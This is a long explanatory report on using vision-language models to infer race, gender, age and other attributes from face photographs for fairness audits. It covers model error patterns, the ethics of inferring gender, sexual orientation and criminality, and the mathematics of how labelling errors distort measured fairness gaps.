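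InternVL2.5's 69% was the highest overall score in the study, but with that crop it still misclassified most Southeast Asian faces. Dream-VL, the best of the diffusion models, scored 68%. With the tight crop, LaViDa-LLaDA correctly classified one of the 284 Latino faces and three of the 284 Southeast Asian ones. MMaDA-MixCoT correctly classified none in either group. Atabuzzaman and Thomas checked that every answer from the diffusion models was one of the seven valid labels, so the errors were wrong labels rather than unreadable output.

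The specialised FairFace classifier does better on its own dataset, where *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports accuracy of 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for all others. The classifier has an advantage there because it was trained on photographs from the same collection, labelled in the same way. On images from other sources, it too misclassified most Latino and Southeast Asian faces.

### A confusion matrix

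A confusion matrix shows which labels the misread faces receive, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Each row shows what share of one true group the labeller assigns to each label. The matrix below gives the percentages for LaViDa-Dream with the tight crop. Atabuzzaman and Thomas report the correct share and the two most common labels for each group, and the last column holds the remainder.

| Reference label | Black | East Asian | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | White | Remainder |
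|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | **86** | 11 | | | | | | 3 |
| East Asian | 2 | **98** | | | | | | 0 |
| Indian | | 40 | **25** | | | | | 35 |
| Latino | 19 | 63 | | **1** | | | | 17 |
| Middle Eastern | | 44 | | | **17** | | 26 | 13 |
| Southeast Asian | | 84 | | | 6 | **5** | | 5 |
| White | | 34 | | | | | **56** | 10 |

The model labels 98% of East Asian faces correctly, but it also overuses that label for other groups. "East Asian" is its most common label for Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces, and its second most common for Black and White faces. Of every 100 Latino faces, the model labels 63 East Asian, 19 Black and one Latino. Of every 100 Southeast Asian faces, it labels 84 East Asian.

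The columns determine how large each group appears to be. If nᵢ is the true number of people in group *i* and Mᵢⱼ is the share of them that the labeller assigns to group *j*, then

counted size of group j = n₁M₁ⱼ + n₂M₂ⱼ + … + nₖMₖⱼ

Each group in this test has 284 faces, so the model labels 284 × (0.11 + 0.98 + 0.40 + 0.63 + 0.44 + 0.84 + 0.34), or about 1,060, faces as East Asian. That is 53% of all faces in the test, while the true share is 14%. The annotators considered only about a quarter of those 1,060 faces East Asian.

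The distortion also depends on who is in the photographs. If the identity-check company had 10,000 customers, of whom 60% were White, 20% Latino, 10% Black, 5% East Asian and 5% Southeast Asian, the model would label about 4,300 of them East Asian at the rates above. Nearly half of those would be White, more than a quarter Latino and one in nine East Asian. The model would correctly identify about 20 of the 2,000 Latino customers.

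Another labeller would distort the same customer base differently. LLaVA-1.5 also labelled most Southeast Asian faces East Asian (73%), but its most common label for both Latino and Middle Eastern faces was White. MMaDA-MixCoT's most common label for Latino faces was Indian. An auditor therefore needs a confusion matrix for the specific labeller and crop used, not one from a similar model.

### Possible causes

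Training data is often blamed for differences in accuracy between groups. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, trained the same ordinary gender classifier on three datasets. It correctly classified 55% of Black women after training on UTKFace, 65% after FairFace, and 72% after BalancedFace, a collection they built to even out combinations of age, race and gender. Across the same three datasets, accuracy for Black men fell from 92.5% to 75.8% and then 73.5%. Averaged over both sexes, the classifier was no more accurate on Black faces with BalancedFace than with UTKFace, but its errors were split more evenly between men and women.

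The experiment shows that the choice of photographs can shift errors between groups. However, Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into training and test images, so the three versions were apparently tested on different photographs too, and the differences in their errors may not come from training alone. Repeating the experiment with a VLM would cost far more.

The diffusion models LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA share a training pipeline and an image encoder but use different language models. With the tight crop, LaViDa-Dream labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA labelled 37% of them Indian and 24% White. So the images used to train a VLM can't fully explain its errors, and the language model's earlier training seems to matter too.

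Some labels are hard for any model because the borders between categories are vague. Faces that annotators call Latino can resemble faces they call White, Indian or Middle Eastern, and it is hard to tell East Asian from Southeast Asian by face alone. Classifiers do much better when the difficult categories are left out. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP and FairFace both scored 95% to 96% on race for computer-generated faces with four categories, none of them Latino or Middle Eastern. Generated faces may, however, be easier to classify than real ones.

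The effect of close alternatives is clearest for age. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) asked LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024, to choose the age band of a face from the FairFace dataset from four options. The model was right 88% of the time when the wrong options were random and 53% when they were neighbouring bands. An auditor who only needs to tell people under 30 from people over 60 can therefore expect far fewer errors than one who needs ten-year bands.

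Still, vague racial categories explain only part of the errors on race. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that if the labels were the main problem, different models would tend to make the same mistakes, but the two LaViDa models assign the same faces to different groups. The argument is persuasive for the extreme cases, because reasonable disagreement about where one category ends and another begins would not lead a labeller to call 63% of Latino faces and 34% of White faces East Asian. It is weaker for a model like InternVL2.5, which scores 54% on Latino faces with a loose crop, because some of its errors may be on faces that people would also disagree about.

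Switching to the loose crop raised every model's accuracy on Latino faces, with LLaVA-1.5 rising from 24% to 52%. But seven of the nine models became less accurate on White faces, and LLaVA-1.5 fell from 80% to 62%. The extra context may have led LLaVA-1.5 to label more faces Latino, whether or not they were, but the study doesn't report the loose-crop confusion matrix needed to check this. MMaDA-MixCoT's accuracy on East Asian faces rose from 7% to 32%, and Atabuzzaman and Thomas suspect that it relied heavily on the background. A model that relies on the background might fail on identity photographs, where the background is usually plain.

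There is less evidence on image quality. NIST lists it among the influences on age estimates, together with sex, region of birth and age. It says that these factors interact, so a poor camera may reduce accuracy more for one group than for another. NIST's border-crossing photographs come from webcams and often have bad lighting and turned heads. Lighting may also explain Phi-4's switch from "type 3" to "type 4" between the two editions of Casual Conversations, since it changes how dark skin looks in photographs. Elobaid did not test this, and the two editions also differ in their participants.

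### How far newer models close the gaps

Neither Elobaid nor Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, and most of the others are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The tested models' scores are a poor guide to what the best models can now do, but the differences between those scores suggest which gaps are likely to close.

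Giving most people the same answer seems to be a weakness of small models. Gemini did not do this on skin type, or when Elobaid asked which of six countries a person came from. On the country task, it was right for 83% of people, ranging from 72% for Mexicans to 96% for Indians. Qwen answered "USA" for 67% of people and was right for 39%. A newer and larger model would probably do at least as well as Gemini on both tasks.

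Progress on race is less even. With the loose crop, accuracy on Southeast Asian faces was 20% for LLaVA-1.5 and 51% for Qwen2.5-VL, which came out more than a year later. On Latino faces, it was 52% for LLaVA-1.5 and 39% for Qwen2.5-VL. Better vision may not fix this, because matching FairFace's labels depends partly on separating the groups the same way its annotators did.

The company can find out how a new model performs by labelling a small sample of its own photographs by hand. For a group with n photographs and a measured accuracy a, the 95% margin of error is roughly

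margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

With 100 photographs of Latino customers and a measured accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a model that mislabels almost the whole group, as several of these models do. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 95% would take several hundred photographs per group.

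## What a photograph can and cannot show about a person's identity

Before a company labels photographs by hand to check its automated labeller, it has to decide what the labels should record. A race label might record the group a customer identifies with or the group strangers would put the customer in, and these can differ even when both are correct. A photograph may contain no reliable sign of a person's sexual orientation or politics, although the labeller can still give an answer.

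### Which label a fairness question needs

In a test of whether people treat others worse after seeing their faces, such as Airbnb's test of its hosts, the right reference label is race as an observer perceives it. The photograph shows much of what the hosts saw.

Self-identified race is usually the right measure for studying unequal outcomes in a population. A regulator who asks whether Latino customers fail identity checks more often probably means everyone who identifies as Latino, including people strangers assume are White.

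Grouping people by perceived race instead of self-identified race can change the measured gap between groups, even if every label is correct. Suppose 100 customers identify as Latino, and observers see 60 of them as Latino and 40 as White. Everyone who identifies as White also looks White to observers. The classifier accepts 70% of the customers who look Latino and 90% of those who look White, regardless of how they identify. By perceived race, the gap is 20 percentage points. By self-identified race, the Latino acceptance rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 90% = 78%, so the gap is 12 points.

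FairFace's race labels record how annotators perceived the people in its photographs, and they include no mixed-race category. Someone with a Black parent and a White parent gets a single label, which may depend on who labeled the photograph.

### One driver, two recorded races

Police officers can perceive the same person's race differently. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) tracks drivers across 6.1 million traffic stops in Arizona, Colorado and Texas, where officers record the race they perceive. Officers recorded different races at different stops for 9% of the roughly 805,000 drivers stopped more than once. Three quarters of the inconsistent cases involved drivers recorded as both White and Hispanic. Some of the inconsistencies may be clerical errors, but drivers stopped more than once averaged only 2.5 stops, and more stops would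 probably have revealed more disagreement.

Gera and Pierson used the inconsistency to test for bias. The usual difficulty in such tests is that two drivers of different races may also differ in other ways that affect whether police search them. Comparing each driver with themselves avoids most of this problem. The model is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + δrᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is 1 if police searched driver *i* at stop *t*, and rᵢₜ is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if White. Xᵢₜ stands for circumstances such as place and time, and εᵢₜ for chance. Each driver has a personal baseline, αᵢ, so only drivers whose recorded race changes help estimate δ, the effect of being seen as Hispanic.

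Among the 54,170 drivers recorded both ways, police were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they saw the driver as Hispanic (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.5). Police searched these drivers at 1.7% of stops, so the difference is about a quarter of the average rate. The difference stayed similar after Gera and Pierson controlled for location, time and the individual officer. The pattern was the same for arrests in the two states with arrest data.

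The main uncertainty is the order of events, since an officer might search a driver first and then be more inclined to write down "Hispanic". Gera and Pierson think this less likely, because people judge race very quickly, and they point out that it would also be a worrying bias. Officers have also sometimes recorded minority drivers as White to hide disparities, which would make the test understate the bias. The estimate applies only to drivers whom some officers see as Hispanic and others do not.

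A vision-language model could not have supplied the race labels for this test. If it assigned each driver one race from a licence photograph, rᵢₜ would not vary for any driver, and the test would have nothing to estimate. Audits of human decisions have a milder version of this problem, because the model's label represents the race a typical observer would perceive, which may differ from what the decision-maker perceived.

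### Gender and gender expression

*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) distinguishes sex, gender and gender expression, which gender classifiers tend to merge. Sex concerns the body, gender is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or neither, and gender expression is how a person presents to others, for example through hair and make-up. A photograph of a face shows some gender expression and some physical features that correlate with sex. It doesn't show gender, but the three match for most people, which is why labellers can score above 95%.

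Early research on automatic gender recognition mostly ignored people whose gender differs from what their appearance suggests. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on the technology published between 1995 and 2017. About 95% treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 72% treated it as unchangeable. When one system tagged a photograph as female, its developers wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes also read 12 studies that used such software, mostly to analyse social networks, and none mentioned transgender people.

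*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. On average, the services matched the hashtag for 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Amazon's service labelled 38% of the trans men female. Scheuerman and colleagues set the score for the agender, genderqueer and nonbinary hashtags at 0% without running a test, because the services could only return male or female. One genderqueer user had told people in the caption not to use "she" or "her", but every service labelled the photograph female.

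Those services are now seven years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a 2026 model. Vision-language models can offer more gender options, but they may rarely choose them. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) added "nonbinary" to the choices given to InternVL2-8B, an open model, for labelling people in computer-generated images. The model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. The people are not real, so there is no correct number to compare this with. Other projects leave the option out. For example, Girrbach and colleagues state that their labels for web images cover only perceived binary gender.

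Whether a model labels an image can also depend on the wording of the request. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on labelling 630 images as male or female. The model refused much more often when the prompt included a transgender or non-binary persona. Neither test measures accuracy on photographs of trans people. To measure this for its own labeller, the identity-check company would need photographs from trans customers who had agreed to take part.

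### Misgendering and labels used only in aggregate

Keyes's argument about harm mostly concerns labels that trigger an action. Developers have proposed bathroom entrances that alert a guard when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in, and billboards that switch to dresses when they detect a woman. A guard could then question a trans man, or a billboard could switch to dresses as he approaches. Keyes cites research in which misgendering by other people hurt self-esteem and led people to expect rejection. Quaresmini and Zanotti add that people can correct a person who misgenders them but usually can't correct a machine.

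A correct label may also be welcome. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a trans woman who had posted about a hard day with gender dysphoria, the distress that some trans people feel about their body or how others treat them. The services labelled her "lady" and "girl", and she might have been pleased to see those labels.

A company that uses labels only for group statistics can respond to the misgendering argument by saying that its customers never see the labels. This is a good answer, provided that the company deletes the labels and nobody uses them for anything else.

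It doesn't answer Keyes's other objection, that a male/female labeller makes trans people impossible to study. Suppose 50 of the company's 5,000 male customers are trans, and the classifier accepts 60% of their photographs and 90% of other men's. Even if the labeller put every man in the right group, the company would see only a combined acceptance rate for men of 89.7%. The 30-point gap between trans men and other men would lower that rate by just 0.3 points, too little for anyone to notice.

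Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people correct the label. This would suit a product that shows users their label, but not a test designed so that nobody sees the labels. A company that contacts customers to confirm an inferred gender could instead ask them for their gender, offer more than two answers and let them decline. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that some people would still reject every category on the list.

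### Sexual orientation and politics

Physiognomy is the practice of reading character from faces. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces it from ancient Greece through the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso to Nazi racial classification, and argues that some recent machine-learning research revives the same concerns.

In the best-known example, Wang and Kosinski claimed in a 2018 paper that neural networks could detect sexual orientation from facial images more accurately than people could. Critics replied that such classifiers pick up presentation, such as grooming and the style of the photograph, and nothing biological. For example, Datta and colleagues mention research suggesting that gay people may choose more vibrant backgrounds for their profile pictures than straight people.

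Both sides can accept that a classifier beat chance on a particular set of photographs, but they disagree about why. The reason affects where the classifier would work. If the critics are right, its accuracy should fall on photographs taken under standard conditions, and in places or decades with different fashions. The technology could still do harm in that case, because a classifier can expose someone through their haircut as well as the shape of their jaw.

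Even a real signal would be of little use for a fairness test. Suppose 5% of customers are gay, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of gay customers and 80% of straight ones. Among 1,000 customers, it labels as gay 40 of the 50 gay customers and 190 of the 950 straight ones. About five in six of the people it labels gay are straight, so the acceptance rate for that group would mostly reflect how straight customers were treated.

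Claims about inferring politics have a similar weakness. Datta and colleagues cite a 2010 psychology paper by Rule and Ambady, which reported that Democrats and Republicans can be told apart by their faces. Support for the two parties differs by race, age and gender, so a classifier could beat chance by estimating those three attributes alone. Its political labels would then add little to the race, age and gender labels the company already had.

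### Models that refuse to guess but agree to alter

Datta and colleagues tested whether two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, would judge sexual orientation. They mostly used computer-generated faces to avoid subjecting real people to such judgements. On a sample of 150 faces, both models consistently refused to say whether a person was gay or straight. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's model 91%.

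The same models refused far less often when asked to alter a face. For each of 1,002 faces, Datta and colleagues made eight requests, trying each up to five times. Each request combined one of four racial or ethnic groups with "gay" or "straight". They prohibited flags, symbols and extra people because the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners in a pilot. OpenAI's model refused 17% to 30% of the requests, depending on which collection the faces came from, and Gemini refused at most about 0.1%. On 100 real FairFace photographs, OpenAI's model refused 21% of requests and Gemini refused 3%.

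OpenAI's model refused requests for "gay" more often than requests for "straight", and sometimes accepted a request it had refused on another try. The main experiments ended in January 2026, and informal repeats as late as August gave similar results.

Datta and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with about 50% when both sets of images came from the same request. Accuracy was still 85% after cropping to the face, so backgrounds don't explain the result. But some difference was almost inevitable because the researchers had prompted the model to produce one.

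In one classifier, hair accounted for about half of the evidence on female-looking faces and about a quarter on male-looking ones. Datta and colleagues connect this to the stereotype that lesbians have short hair, but the scores show only which part of the image mattered, not whether the hair got shorter.

The models also wrote a short character sketch of each altered face, without being told about the alteration. Jobs in fashion and theatre came up more often for the "gay" versions, and soccer for the "straight" ones. A model that refuses a direct question can therefore still reveal an association when given a different task. But these faces had been exaggerated to fit a stereotype, and the people in them don't exist, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can determine a real person's orientation from an ordinary photograph.

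CLIP has no built-in way to abstain from labeling an image. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset produced outputs resembling human impressions of sexuality and trustworthiness. More training data seems to have brought the models closer to what people assume about faces, but that does not make their outputs accurate.

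Such a label could still suit one narrow purpose, studying discrimination based on perceived orientation. An interviewer who turns down men he thinks are gay is acting on how they look to him, whether or not he is right. The reference labels for such a study would have to come from observers' guesses. Datta and colleagues decided against collecting these guesses, because asking people to guess orientation from a face encourages the bias they were criticising.

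### Competence and criminality

Chatbots that decline to infer from a photo whether someone is gay will readily judge how competent that person looks. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed four models pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had adjusted these faces to look more or less competent, based on ratings from human participants. The models had to pick the more or less competent person, or choose someone to run a university, receive an investment or manage retirement savings. The table shows how often their choice favoured the face designed to look more competent, where chance is 50%.

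| Model | Judging competence (%) | Hiring and investing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | 89.4 |

These percentages measure agreement with a human prejudice, and research has found little or no truth in such judgements. All three newer models relied on the face more than GPT-4o did in hiring or investment decisions, so better reasoning did not remove the bias. None of the four is among the leading models of late 2026.

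Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would pick the expected face about 63% of the time in the competence task, which suggests that the models exaggerate the human bias. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough. People disagree with one another about a face, while a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give similar answers, so part of the gap may reflect the model's consistency rather than a stronger bias.

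Lehr and colleagues tested judgements about crime on GPT-4o only. When asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, the model picked the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time. The figure was 91% for the most different pairs and close to chance for the most similar ones. The researchers had dropped questions that GPT-4o wouldn't answer, and their prompts told it to go with its instincts when unsure. The experiment therefore shows how the model picks when pushed to choose, and it might not make such a judgement unprompted.

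Image models can also reproduce a stereotype of what a criminal looks like. In Datta and colleagues' study, OpenAI's model and Gemini accepted more than 97% of requests to make someone look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. An early version of the prompt produced police placards and mugshot backgrounds. After Datta and colleagues banned these, a classifier could still distinguish the "criminal" faces 77% to 86% of the time. For images from the open model Qwen, accuracy was only 54% to 61%, so not all image models share the two commercial models' stereotype.

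Researchers have claimed to find criminality in real faces too. Datta and colleagues cite a 2020 paper, since retracted, on detecting "criminal tendency" from facial images. Faces could correlate with criminal records even if they had no relation to character, because a record depends partly on whom the police search and arrest. Gera and Pierson found that officers search the same driver more often when they see that driver as Hispanic. A classifier trained on criminal records could therefore do better than chance by learning which faces attract police attention.

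## How labelling errors distort a measured fairness gap

A labeller makes some mistakes even for attributes that a photograph shows fairly well, and each mistake puts a person in the wrong group when the company compares acceptance rates. How far this distorts the measured gap depends partly on how many people are mislabelled, but it can depend even more on what the audited model decided about them.

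### One labeller, three measured gaps

Suppose an audited model approves 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. The true demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. The labeller mislabels 100 members of A (10%) as B and 200 members of B (20%) as A. It therefore labels 1,100 people A and 900 people B, and 85% of its labels are correct.

The first case assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. The model then approves 60% of the mislabelled members of A and 40% of the mislabelled members of B, the same rates as for the rest of each group. Among the people labelled A, it approves 540 members of A and 80 of B. Among those labelled B, it approves 320 members of B and 60 of A.

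measured gap = (620 ÷ 1,100) − (380 ÷ 900) = 56.4% − 42.2% = 14.1 points

Now change only which 200 members of B the labeller misreads:

| Decisions on the 200 misread members of B | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 approvals, 120 refusals | 56.4% | 42.2% | 14.1 points |
| 200 refusals | 49.1% | 51.1% | −2.0 points |
| 200 approvals | 67.3% | 28.9% | 38.4 points |

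In the second row, the audit would report that the model slightly favours B. The labeller has the same accuracy and confusion matrix in all three rows, so an auditor could not use either to determine which row applies.

### Independent errors make the gap look smaller

The first row assumes independent errors, meaning labelling errors that, within a true group, are unrelated to what the audited model decides. Let δ be the true gap, e₁ the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and e₂ the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. Each labelled group is a mixture, so its approval rate moves towards the other group's:

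approval rate of people labelled A = true rate of A − e₁δ

approval rate of people labelled B = true rate of B + e₂δ

measured gap = δ(1 − e₁ − e₂)

Zhu and colleagues state this result as a bound. With two groups and independent labelling errors, the measured gap is off by at most δ(e₁ + e₂). Their proof shows that it is off by exactly this amount if the labeller does better than chance. In the example, e₁ is 200 ÷ 1,100, or 18.2%, and e₂ is 100 ÷ 900, or 11.1%. The measured gap is therefore off by 20 × 29.3%, or 5.9 points, which accounts for the fall from 20 to 14.1.

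With two groups, independent labelling errors can make a gap look smaller than it is, but they can't create one or reverse it. An auditor who could be sure the errors were independent could treat the measured gap as a minimum for the true gap.

The way errors are split between the two groups also has a small effect on the measured gap. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* proves that, for two groups of equal size and a fixed number of independent errors, the measurement is most accurate when the errors are split as unevenly as possible. The measured gap would be 15.4 points if the labeller misread 300 members of B and none of A, but 14.0 if it misread 150 of each. For the same number of errors, choosing the labeller whose errors are split most evenly would therefore make this measurement slightly less accurate.

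The formula also implies that the same labels should shrink every audited model's gap by the same proportion, so the fairest model should still look the fairest. Zhu and colleagues give an example where it didn't. They trained models to predict who will reoffend using COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records, and inferred race from surnames. The measured gaps were about 2 points, while the true gaps were over 10. The inferred labels also made a random forest look fairer than a decision tree, although the decision tree was fairer.

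Their main COMPAS results are less extreme. With name-based labellers that were right 69% of the time on average, the measured gaps were 12 to 15 points, while the true gaps were 20 to 26. For each of the seven models, the measured gap was 49% to 59% of the true gap, close to the constant proportion that independent errors would produce. But even this small variation was enough to misrank one model, which had the second-largest true gap and the second-smallest measured gap.

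### Errors that depend on the decision

Without independence, the formula needs a second term. Let D be the number of approvals that the mistakes add to the people labelled A, beyond what independent errors would add. The same number disappears from the people labelled B. If the labeller labels N₁ people A and N₂ people B, then

measured gap = δ(1 − e₁ − e₂) + D(1 ÷ N₁ + 1 ÷ N₂)

In the second row of the table, independent errors would have labelled 80 approved members of B as A, but none were labelled that way, so D is −80. The second term is −80 × (1 ÷ 1,100 + 1 ÷ 900), or −16.16 points, and the total is 14.14 − 16.16 = −2.02 points. In the third row, D is 120, so the second term adds 24.24 points.

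The true gap δ does not appear in the second term, so errors of this kind can produce a measured gap even when δ is zero. If the model approved half of each group but refused all 200 misread members of B, the measured gap would be −20 points.

Zhu and colleagues bound the same effect for any number of groups. Their bound has an extra term that compares the labeller's confusion matrix among people who received a given decision with its confusion matrix for everyone. This term is zero if the two matrices are identical. Otherwise, it grows with the average approval rate, however small the true gap is.

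*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* proves that a model can approve deserving people in two groups at the same rate and still have a measured gap of 100 percentage points, even with the most accurate labeller that the available information allows. This can happen when the labeller and the model both rely on the same single feature, so that everyone with it is labelled A and approved, and everyone without it is labelled B and refused.

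The paper also tested seven gender labellers on American census records. The audited model predicted who had a high income, and the true gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified high earners was 11.5 points. The labellers were between 82.7% and 84.5% accurate, but the gaps measured with their labels ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. The least accurate labeller gave the closest estimate, 12.0 points. Six of the seven gaps were too large. Independent errors could not have caused this, but the labellers and the income model both used facts such as marital status and occupation.

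### When the labeller and the audited model see the same photograph

The identity-check company has good reason to doubt that its labeller's errors are independent of its classifier's, because both use the same photograph. Bad lighting, heavy make-up or a fringe that covers part of the face can cause errors in both.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each upload a photograph, and 100 of the men's photographs and 200 of the women's are too dark to show a face. The classifier rejects all the dark photographs and accepts 90% of the others. It therefore accepts 81% of the men and 72% of the women, a gap of 9 percentage points.

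The labeller labels every clear photograph correctly and every dark one male. The models tested by Marin-Llobet and colleagues similarly mostly guessed "male" when a face was hidden. The labeller labels 1,200 people male, and the classifier accepts 810 of them (67.5%). It labels 800 people female, and the classifier accepts 720 of them (90%). Although the labeller is 90% accurate, the audit measures a gap of 22.5 percentage points in the women's favour.

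Some experimental evidence of this problem comes from real photographs. Zhu and colleagues audited a smile detector on CelebA using a gender labeller that was 92.6% accurate, and the measured gap between women and men was off by 15%. They then flipped some of the labels at random to simulate weaker labellers. The error in the gap fell to 7% at 82% accuracy, but rose to 30% at 76% accuracy and 78% at 58% accuracy.

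Random flips shrink a measured gap, so this pattern suggests that the original gap was too large and that the first flips offset the excess. If so, the labeller's mistakes were not independent of the smile detector's decisions. Smiling may make the labeller more likely to classify a face as female, as it may have done with the InsightFace classifier. The labeller would then count some smiling men as women and some unsmiling women as men, which would exaggerate the difference in how often the two groups smile. Consistent with this, the error was only 3% when Zhu and colleagues compared women and men who were all actually smiling.

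The overlap may be larger still when the audited model is itself a vision-language model that judges people by their looks. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked such models hiring, legal and healthcare questions about photographs of faces. The models routinely inferred qualifications, threat or illness from a face instead of declining to answer. A beard or glasses could change both that judgement and the inferred label.

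An auditor could repeat the measurement with a second labeller, as *EquiSteer* (2026) does for a gap in computer-generated images. Similar results would be somewhat reassuring, but both labellers may make the same mistake on a dark photograph.

Independence is more plausible when the labeller uses different information from the audited model. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* describes a model that used footballers' ages and skill ratings to predict whether they earned more than the median wage, and a labeller that used their names to guess whether they were English or German. The errors were close to independent in a statistical check. The measured gap was still wrong by 8 points on average, when the true gap averaged 14, because the labeller mislabelled a quarter of the players.

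### Which way the error goes

Labels can be related to the decision even when they come from a different source. American regulators used BISG, the method based on surnames and addresses, to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics objected that it exaggerates racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when the method exaggerates them.

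Chen and colleagues imagine a rich area with 70 residents from an advantaged group A and 30 from a disadvantaged group B, and a poor area with the numbers reversed. The labeller knows only where people live. It can assign everyone to the more likely group, so that all residents of the rich area count as A. Or it can divide each person between the groups by probability, as LinkedIn does, so that each resident of the rich area counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. The table shows the gaps in percentage points under three lending policies. The first two policies are Chen and colleagues' own, and the third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped.

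| Approval in rich area, A / B | Approval in poor area, A / B | True gap | Gap using the likelier group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Assigning people to the likelier group overstates the gap under all three policies, because it counts successful members of B in the rich area as A and unsuccessful members of A in the poor area as B. Weighting is exact when the lender treats neighbours alike. It understates the gap when the lender favours A over B within each area, and overstates it when the lender favours B. These errors arise because weighting gives neighbours the same weights, which obscures the difference in how the lender treats them.

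Chen and colleagues prove a general version. The measured gap is too large if the lender approves members of B mislabelled as A more often than correctly labelled members of either group, and approves members of A mislabelled as B less often than correctly labelled members of either group. If all these comparisons are reversed, the measured gap is too small. If only some are reversed, the direction of the error depends on the sizes of the differences and the number of labelling mistakes.

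They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had stated their race. When they inferred race using only each neighbourhood's racial make-up, assigning each applicant to one group overstated the gap with White applicants for both Black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated it, as in the table's last row. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, assignment could overstate or understate the gap.

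The overstatement tended to grow as Chen and colleagues raised the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90%, and the share of applicants with no label rose from 6.5% to 63%. The applicants who still had labels lived in the most segregated neighbourhoods, where race and income were most closely linked.

Something similar can happen with photographs. A labeller is usually most confident about people who look typical of their group, and a decision-maker may treat those people differently from the rest of the group. This is why sorting by perceived race exaggerated the gap in the earlier example of Latino customers.

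Weighting carries an extra risk with CLIP. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, so that 70% of the people given a probability of 0.7 belong to the group. CLIP's probabilities may not meet this condition.

### When the correct decision is also an estimate

To test for equalized odds, the company also needs to know which photographs deserved acceptance. If it uses a model to estimate this too, the measurement will contain a second set of errors. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) studies only this second set, assuming that the group labels are correct.

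Suppose that in each group, at least 90% of the photographs the model labels usable are usable, and that it identifies at least 90% of the usable ones. Prost and colleagues prove that the measured gap can then be wrong by up to 20 points. In the worst case, the classifier rejects all the photographs from one group that the model wrongly included and accepts all those the model wrongly left out, which lowers that group's measured acceptance rate by 10 points. The opposite pattern in the other group raises its measured rate by 10 points.

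In simulations with random acceptance rates, 95% of the errors were less than about half the maximum. The errors also partly cancel if the model makes the same kinds of mistake in both groups. But Prost and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to errors in the group labels themselves, where the sources of error are harder to separate.

An error of a few percentage points matters most when the decision is rare. Khazaie and colleagues found gaps that were small in percentage points, yet one group received adverse judgements several times as often as another.

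### Small groups and combinations of groups

As with the labels for sexual orientation, mislabelled members of a large group can outnumber the real members of a small one. Suppose 9,500 of the company's 10,000 customers belong to a majority and 500 to a minority, and the labeller mislabels 10% of each. It labels 950 majority customers and 450 minority customers as minority, so about two thirds of the people with that label belong to the majority.

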